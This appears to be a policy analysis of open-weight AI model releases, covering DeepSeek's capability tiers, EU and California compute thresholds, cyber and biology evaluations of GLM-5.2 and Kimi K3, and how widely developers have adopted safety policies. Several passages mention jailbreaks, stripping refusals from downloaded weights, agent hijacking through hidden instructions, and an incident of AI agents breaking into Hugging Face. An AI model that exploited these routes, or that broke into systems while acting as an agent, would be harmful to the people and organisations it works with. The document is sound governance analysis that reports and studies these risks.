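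Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication. Hugging Face has since counted 410,074 downloads in one month, and its page for the model lists 37 compressed versions and three further-trained ones. Some organisations will have downloaded the model more than once, but nobody could recall every copy.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 has more detailed rules for this problem than the other three cases do. The company had previously stated in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* that it publicly released all its model weights. Under the new policy, it still favours open weights but no longer publishes them automatically. It approves a model for use on its own website and API separately from approving it for download.

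The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators must establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Zhao, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"*). If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests without the filters on its servers. These results better reflect how a downloaded copy will behave. Concordia AI's outside evaluation in November found that removing the filters made a DeepSeek model behave noticeably worse.

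DeepSeek then assigns the model to a tier in each area by comparing it with two reference groups. One contains the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other contains the world's leading models available only through controlled access. If *s* is the model's ability in an area, *O* that of the strongest open-weight model and *F* that of the closed frontier, the tiers are:

- **L1**, where *s* < *O*. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessment.
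- **L2**, where *O* ≤ *s* < *F*. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after publication), consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3**, where *s* ≥ *F*. DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which it must record internally, and the committee agrees.

A red line is a level of danger that a model should never reach. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where a model operates, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese outlet Phoenix Tech.

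Setting a tier for each area separately is a strength of the scheme. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that overall benchmark rankings don't determine the tier, so a model that is mediocre overall but excels at one dangerous skill should still get a close look. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate a model to be separate from those that release it.

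Outsiders would find the rest hard to check. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, product, operations, safety and legal staff, and it can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The company does promise to state in each model card which risks it assessed and why it published the model.

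As of 5 December, it is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy, is revising it or has only moved the document. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published the policy, Guancha reported that the file had disappeared from the company's website and printed screenshots of the page before and after. Guancha gave no reason for the removal and worked from copies that other people had saved. A day later, ChinaTechNews described the policy as if it were in force, without mentioning the removal. If DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy, the 39-month adoption lag calculated earlier has no end date yet.

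### One model through the tiers

One can try the scheme on a real model using the scores on Z.ai's model card. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 scores 83.3% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find known security flaws. Suppose DeepSeek had applied its policy to that model in August 2026 and used CyberGym alone to set the tier for cyberattacks.

| Date | V4-Pro-0813 | Strongest other open-weight model | Strongest closed model | Tier |
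|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 August | 83.3 | 80.0 (Kimi K3) | 83.8 (Claude Fable 5) | L2 |
| From 28 August | 83.3 | 84.5 (GLM-5.3) | 83.8 (Claude Fable 5) | L1 |

Before 28 August, DeepSeek's model is in L2, so DeepSeek would have to compare it with the red lines, apply safeguards that survive publication, consider staging the release and persuade its committee. When Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 on 28 August, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, where the ordinary assessment is enough, even though it is still just as good at finding flaws.

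The outcome depends on small differences in score. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a score near 84% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. V4-Pro-0813 scored only half a point below Claude Fable 5, and a cautious evaluator might have put it in L3 from the start.

A model's level also depends on which test is used. GLM-5.3 would be in L3 on CyberGym, where it outscored every closed model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it would be in L2, because its score of 54.4% falls between Kimi K3's 32.2% and Claude Fable 5's 78.0%. (CAISI's own test, on NIST's website, also gave Kimi K3 32%.) The rules also conflict once an open-weight model has passed the closed ones, as GLM-5.3 has on CyberGym. A model that scores 84.0% there is both below the open reference, as in L1, and above the closed one, as in L3.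 DeepSeek's experts would presumably settle such cases by judgement, which makes their independence more important.

### A threshold that rises with competitors

A tier tied to other companies' models becomes easier to leave as those companies advance. *O* can only go up, because nobody can withdraw a published model. *F* will also tend to rise as the frontier labs improve their products. A model can therefore fall from L3 to L2 and then to L1 without becoming any safer.

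DeepSeek's red lines are meant to be fixed, which limits the problem, but the red-line analysis is required only in L2 and L3. If a less careful developer published a model well past a red line for biological weapons, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker model in L1, even if it was also past the red line. The ordinary safety assessment might still prevent its release, and DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to include a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Neither safeguard is as firm as a rule against releasing any model past a red line.

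The defence is that attackers who can already download a stronger model do not need a second, weaker one, so DeepSeek would lose users without protecting anybody if it held back. This is fairly persuasive when the two models are close substitutes, but less so if the second is cheaper to run, easier to customise or better in an attacker's language. Thinking Machines looked for these kinds of difference in Inkling.

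If several developers adopted the same rule, the one with the weakest standards would set the level for all of them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. DeepSeek could reduce the problem by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier. It would then have to run more evaluations and sometimes give up a release, so the incentive view applies even to a company with written rules on loss of control.

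### Openness as a safety measure

Supporters of open weights reply that publishing them is good for safety. Outside researchers can inspect a downloaded model, retrain it and look for dangerous abilities without asking its maker's permission. They need the weights to run a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines also warns that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and deploy AI could concentrate in a few labs, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. DeepSeek argues that an organisation with its own copy is more resilient because it doesn't depend on one supplier.

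Defenders have already benefited from models they can run themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the request, so it used GLM-5.2. KIberblick describes a commercial model that refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. A filter that can't distinguish defence from attack will block some defenders, and a model on their own machine has no such filter. Even Fasano and colleagues, who are critical of GLM-5.3's release, accept that the model can help people secure their systems.

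Attackers get the same freedom. They also have a timing advantage, because they need only one flaw that someone hasn't patched yet. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, exploited the interval between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

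Some tests were more reassuring. In July the American and British government institutes tried Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, and it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. A month later, however, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, with a much higher overall score than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, so a reassuring result for one open-weight model may not hold for the next.

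Hosted access can provide many of the defensive benefits without publication, as the 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview suggest. But the lab chooses who counts as a defender, and a volunteer who maintains a small software library may never pass the vetting. Researchers need the weights to study a model's inner workings, but much of this work can use a model some months behind the frontier. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models like Inkling, which add little to what people can already download, and weakest for the first model with a new dangerous ability, because defenders have had the least time to prepare for it.

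The control view explains only some of the missing safety practices. DeepSeek and Z.ai both run hosted services, so they could keep a dangerous model on their servers and use every safeguard in the table. They give up control by choosing to publish the weights, for reasons that include principle, reputation and the wish to win users from larger competitors. Publication prevents them from monitoring or banning people who misuse a downloaded copy, but it doesn't explain a missing evaluation or safety policy, since a developer can complete both before release.

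## The view that smaller actors should carry lighter duties

The proportionality view holds that not every developer should have to evaluate a model before publishing its weights. On this view, much of the lag in adopting safety practices is proper, because most models from developers behind the frontier couldn't cause the disasters that frontier labs test for. Lawmakers have mostly agreed. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risks from AI, the legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

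### Why most followers may owe less

A model adds risk only if it makes some harm easier to do. A small model that sorts invoices does not help a would-be poisoner who already has a search engine. Even the frontier models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The trial could have missed a moderate effect, but a weaker model from a start-up would probably have helped the novices even less.

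The view is most convincing on loss of control. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. On this account, current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough to start that process, and developers behind the frontier lack the "tons of compute" it would take. danielms's remedy is to stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open-weight models. danielms works for a company that serves such models, and discloses this at the top of the post.

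Compliance also has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's resources. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for developers of the most capable models, requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assurance (checking that the rest works). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people responsible need staff, money, information and computing power. A frontier lab can give each job to a department, but a start-up with twenty employees would struggle to spare four people, and assurance is worth little if people check their own work.

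Stein and colleagues estimate that a month of expert red-teaming costs at least about $125,000 in pay. That is about 0.001% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion a year, but 12.5% for a start-up that earns $1 million. A uniform rule could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the EU's AI Act as "overregulation" and calls the relief that lawmakers added in 2026 "more cosmetic than real".

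The shortage of specialists is another reason to concentrate on a few models. When the European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with enough computation to qualify, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. If each model needed ten red-teamers for a month, the low end of Stein and colleagues' range, the total would be about 168 person-years. Most of that work would go to models that nobody has reason to fear, while frontier labs competed for the same people.

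Practices made for frontier models can also miss what matters in an ordinary product. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the risks that the Code covers as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about refunds needs to know whether the chatbot invents a returns policy or reveals another customer's address, and none of the four risk areas covers that. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, which is too long for a shop that updates its chatbot every fortnight.

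These arguments work well for the shop, and for most hospitals, banks and two-person teams. They work for a company like Z.ai only if its models are also weak, because how much a downloaded model helps someone break into a network depends on the model's capabilities, not on how many people its developer employs.

### Where California and the EU draw the line

Both laws start from training compute, the number of basic calculations a developer uses to train a model. SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A covered developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the whole scheme as "very light-touch".

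The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds, both lower than California's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. The developer of a model above the higher threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those models.

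The European Commission applies a separate test to fine-tuners, treating them as the provider of a new model only if they have significantly changed the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modification must have used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuners will fall below this high threshold, so that they can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

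| Line | Who is above it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²³ | Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documents, information for deployers, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU, 10²⁵ or designation | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The above, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| EU, a third of the original compute | Fine-tuner | A provider's duties, with documents limited to the modification |
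| California, 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | A basic report on each model, and notice of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California, 10²⁶ and $500 million | Large frontier developer | The above, plus a published safety policy that it must follow, with summaries of its risk assessments |

The EU also lightens the duties on providers of open-source models, who are exempt from the first two items in the table's first row unless the model has systemic risk. A fine-tuner who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties.

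The EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a year later the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Kodama and Chen note that New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53 but requires incident reports within 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

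### Z.ai and a fine-tuner under both laws

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows how these lines treat a capable follower. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives its size as 753 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for each token. A standard rule of thumb estimates the compute for the main training run as

*6 × active parameters × training tokens*

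If Z.ai had trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, the result would be

*6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴*

The model's estimated training compute is slightly below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model would reach that threshold with 42 trillion training tokens, or fewer if the estimate included later stages of training. It would need about 417 trillion to reach California's threshold.

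California's law would therefore almost certainly not apply to GLM-5.2. Z.ai is also well below the law's $500 million revenue threshold. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and reports that it has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, revenue would pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai could enter the upper tier in 2029, but only if it had also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

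In the EU, Z.ai counts as placing a model on the market when it offers the weights for download there as part of its business. GLM-5.2 has a permissive open-source licence. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and met the other conditions of the open-source exemption, Z.ai would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. At 42 trillion tokens, training would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Z.ai would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model for systemic risks and reduce them. Below that threshold, the law would require no safety testing unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

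Suppose a two-person team fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ calculations. The threshold for becoming a provider would be a third of 7.2 × 10²⁴, or 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is ten thousand times as much. If the team couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission's fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk would be a third of 10²³, still about 140 times what the team used. California's law wouldn't apply either.

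That is a sensible result for a customer-service tool. But a second team could use the same compute, or much less, to remove GLM-5.2's refusals and republish the weights, and it would be at least as far below both thresholds. The Commission could still treat that team as a provider, because the main test is whether the model's capabilities or risk change significantly, and the one-third figure is only indicative. In practice, both teams would find the guidelines equally reassuring. The guidelines are based on the expectation that large changes to a model take a lot of compute, which is reasonable for adding abilities but wrong for removing safeguards.

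### Whether followers' models have become dangerous

Despite its exemption, California's SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, could pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary. If these models already carry the risks that safety practices were written to address, their developers have no good claim to lighter duties, however small the companies are.

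The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses to help criminals.

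This is good evidence against lighter duties for Z.ai, but it has limits. People can remove refusals from downloaded weights, so a perfect score would have done little to stop a determined attacker. The result is a better measure of Z.ai's effort on safeguards than of the harm the model could do. Refusing dual-use tasks also blocks defenders and researchers. Closed models have weak safeguards too, though their developers can at least patch them. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

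CAISI finished its own test of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model's release. It rated the model as similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

CAISI's results on safeguards were mixed, and partly more favorable to Z.ai than SaferAI's. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step with no stated bad intent. The difference in wording probably explains much of the difference between the two tests, because a model that reacts to malicious wording will help anyone who leaves it out. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive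 biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology result can't show that they would help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI's findings can support either side. Opponents of lighter duties can point to a cyber lag of only four months and to the ten attacks that GLM-5.2 agreed to build. Supporters can reply that the most worrying models are still closed. GLM-5.2 was also better than the other open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker takes over someone else's AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document. This resistance matters more to an ordinary business than exploit development does.

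Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better evidence for the proportionality view. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but that it was much less capable than the best closed models. On the 32-step cyber range, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven.

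One success in ten still matters when retries are cheap. If attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. With a 70% chance per attempt, two would be enough. A range run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. The true chance is very uncertain, because one success in ten is compatible with anything from well under 1% to about 45%. The range has no active defenders, and on a real network each failure might set off an alarm. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once somebody directs it and gets it into the network.

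Whether that counts as the kind of risk the practices were written for depends on the definition. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A thousand break-ins at small companies, each causing $1 million in damage, would add up to $1 billion, but none would qualify. The Kimi K3 result therefore favours the proportionality view on California's definition, but would count against it on a definition that added up smaller attacks.

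Other tests add evidence but don't resolve the dispute. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Those are largely defenders' tasks, and CAISI's exploit tests showed a much wider gap. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". In December, a new independent tracker found that open-weight models also behaved worst when acting as autonomous agents, a finding that concerns accidents as well as deliberate misuse (summarized in Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

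Whether smaller actors should carry lighter duties therefore seems to depend on the risk. For loss of control through self-improvement, danielms is probably right that the danger is concentrated at the frontier. For cyberattacks, the best open-weight models are now capable enough that their developers should have to test them, and Z.ai said as much when it held back GLM-5.3. Biological risk is the hardest to judge. Anthropic introduced its level 3 protections in May 2025, and GLM-5.2 matches the general ability of a model released seven months later. But general ability is a poor guide to how much a model can help with weapons, and nobody has run a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' on an open-weight model this strong.

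Such a trial, with the model's refusals removed, would do more to settle the biology question than another count of refusals. For cyberattacks, the most useful test would be on a cyber range with active defenders and enough attempts to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 40% one. Evidence of real misuse would be better still, but so far there is little that anyone can trace to a particular open-weight model. GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test* gives evidence of interest in misuse, but not of harm. It quotes one of the firm's consultants about Russian-language forums where, within days of GLM-5.2's release, people were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking.

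California's SB 53 won't collect much of this evidence. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of critical incidents, but developers have to report only incidents that involve models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with weaker models, even though the legislature recognised that smaller models might become dangerous.

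### Compute, capability or use

A compute threshold is practical because a developer knows before training whether the rule will apply, and because estimating compute is much cheaper than testing for dangerous abilities. But the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and the proxy gets worse over time. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image classification. An ability that took 10²⁶ calculations when California enacted its law in September 2025 would take only 10²⁵ by March 2028. Distillation could reduce the compute needed further. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.ai, didn't respond when Axios asked for comment.

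Lawmakers can move the threshold, but California's review process may move it in the wrong direction for covering followers whose models become dangerous. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they cover models "at the frontier" and "well-resourced" developers. As frontier labs spend more on training, keeping the threshold at the frontier means raising it, so a follower's model could grow more dangerous every year and remain exempt.

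A capability threshold would address the danger directly, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. The threshold's effect also depends on whether it is fixed or relative. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, so a model several months behind may not be covered even if it could do serious harm, much as a model can drop down DeepSeek's tiers when competitors advance. California's law, by contrast, ignores information that is already public only if the public source is something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too.

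Thresholds based on use suit deployers best. Alongside its rules for models, the AI Act has rules for *high-risk systems*, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety component in a machine. A hospital would have to show that its triage assistant is safe for patients. Many of these rules aren't in force yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in the 2026 amendments, partly because technical standards were late. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the same amendments simplify the obligations of smaller organisations.

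Applying each kind of threshold to the earlier examples shows where it goes wrong:

| Threshold | GLM-5.2 itself | Customer-service version | Republished version without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Exempt in California, near the line in the EU | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fixed level of dangerous ability | Probably covered for cyberattacks | Covered, though it answers questions about refunds | Covered |
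| Use | Mostly exempt, since it has no single purpose | Light duties, matched to the product | Exempt, since attackers don't declare their purpose |

No single threshold handles all three cases well. A compute threshold misses the most dangerous case, a capability threshold alone burdens a harmless product, and a use threshold can't cover a model that its developer has released to everyone.

Combining a compute threshold with capability tests would work better than using either alone. Developers above a low compute threshold could be required to run an inexpensive set of capability tests. Only a worrying result would trigger the expensive duties, such as expert red-teaming and limits on release. Deployers would be responsible for how they use a model, and fine-tuners would take on more duties if they republished a version with weaker safeguards. AISI's short cyber tasks would cost Z.ai less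 than 0.01% of its 2025 revenue, so a developer like Z.ai can't reasonably cite its size as a reason not to run them.

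## How widely model developers have adopted the practices

Z.ai could afford AISI's cyber tests, but one company's finances aren't enough to tell what holds developers back in general. If lack of capacity is the main obstacle, the largest and richest companies should have the strongest policies and the most thorough tests. If incentives matter more, some rich companies should also fall short, and some small ones should adopt practices that require little of them.

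METR has counted published safety policies since 2024, SaferAI has scored their wording, and the Future of Life Institute has graded what companies do as well as what they write. Their work provides good evidence of what companies say they do, less of what they actually do, and very little of whether they base release decisions on test results.

### Who has published a safety policy

In September 2023, Anthropic was the only developer with a frontier safety policy. METR reviewed three such policies in August 2024, had counted twelve by March 2025, and counted the same twelve in December 2025. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, reported by Yicai Global and TechNode, brings the total to at least thirteen if it is still in force.

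All twelve companies are among the twenty that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 or later. DeepSeek never signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, named six signatories that still had no policy in December 2025. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counted neither as a policy for severe risks.

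| Signatories | Published a safety policy | Published something else | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs and large technology companies | 8 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI) | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| Smaller developers | 4 (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver) | 0 | 6 (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI) |

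Eight of the ten larger signatories kept their promise to publish a policy, compared with four of the ten smaller ones. That favours the capacity view, though the numbers are small. But larger companies also attract more attention from journalists and regulators, so incentives could explain the difference too. The table leaves out companies that made no promise, including Alibaba, one of China's largest.

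### What the policies commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve policies for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

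METR's December 2025 review lists nine elements that a policy might contain, such as capability thresholds, security for the weights and conditions for halting a release. The table shows how many of these METR found in each policy.

| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
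| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI looks for practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. The ranking is more informative than the absolute scores, and it gives the capacity view some support. The eight larger companies average 22%, and the four smaller ones average 13%. The smaller companies' average falls to 10% without G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates whose policy SaferAI helped to write.

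Wealth explains little of the variation among the larger companies, however. NVIDIA and Microsoft are among the most valuable companies, and their policies score about half as high as Anthropic's. The policy of Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models, has more of METR's elements than NVIDIA's or xAI's. G42 outscores six of the eight larger companies. SaferAI may have known better than anyone what its own criteria would reward, but G42's case also suggests that a developer without many specialists can write a fairly complete policy with outside help.

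Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, almost three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where copying would score 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic documents a role like that of an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve policies score zero on involving internal auditors. Unwillingness to give anyone else power over a release is a more plausible reason than a lack of suitable staff, since Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA already employ auditors for their accounts.

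In risk analysis, by contrast, a developer that copied the best existing provisions would score only 28%, against a median of 17%. No policy scores above 25% on defining the maximum risk the developer will accept, and even the richest companies haven't worked out how to state that limit in measurable terms. Large and small developers alike lack the knowledge to do this.

### Whether smaller companies kept their policies up

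A policy written for last year's model may not suit this year's. The frontier labs revise their policies often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them since February 2026. Revision doesn't always strengthen a policy, since one of those five versions dropped the pledge to pause. At the end of 2025, METR's list showed updates for only four of the twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It showed none for the other eight, including Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere.

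Naver, a South Korean internet company, has since replaced its policy with NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July 2026, and put its AI Safety Center in charge of it. Under the original, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)*, the company was to assess its most capable systems every three months, or whenever their performance rose sixfold, which it could estimate from training compute. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that the new version extends the company's attention from technical models to its services, including a shopping agent, and the people who use them.

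The change suits a company that earns its money from search and shopping, and supporters of proportionality would probably approve. But testing whether a shopping agent treats customers well cannot replace testing whether the underlying model could help with a weapon. Naver has maintained its policy, but that does not mean it has made the policy stricter about severe risks.

Magic has not yet done the same. In a footnote to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic said it planned to release an updated policy covering the conditions for deployment, safety requirements during training and its approach to alignment research. In its existing policy, the company promised to develop detailed evaluations of four dangers before deploying frontier coding models: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and biological weapons.

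Magic's models may soon test that promise. The company says it is probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models. It matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run and beat every publicly available open base model at predicting unseen text and code. That run used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In September Magic was still looking forward to releasing the model, so the promised evaluations were not yet due.

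As of December 2025, METR's list showed no revision by G42 or by Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses. Cohere's policy concentrates on risks to its customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. It explicitly leaves out nuclear weapons and models that replicate themselves, because Cohere considers research into whether AI could cause such harm still immature. Unlike Cohere, most of the twelve companies don't explain why they exclude a risk.

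### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A company's written policy can't show whether the company tests its models. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, the fourth edition, covers conduct as well as policy. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to seven outside experts in AI and its governance. The risk assessment domain covers tests a company has run on its current flagship model, and the safety frameworks domain covers its written policy.

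The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. The last column below averages the published letter grades for the two domains closest to the practices discussed here.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Average of those two |
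|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | 2.30 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | 2.15 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | 1.50 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | 0.35 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | 0.35 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.00 |

The choice of domains matters most for xAI, which ranks seventh overall but fifth on these two. The reviewers also gave it Fs for current harms, governance, and its plans to control far more powerful AI, and these grades contributed a lot to its failing grade overall. On current harms, they cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

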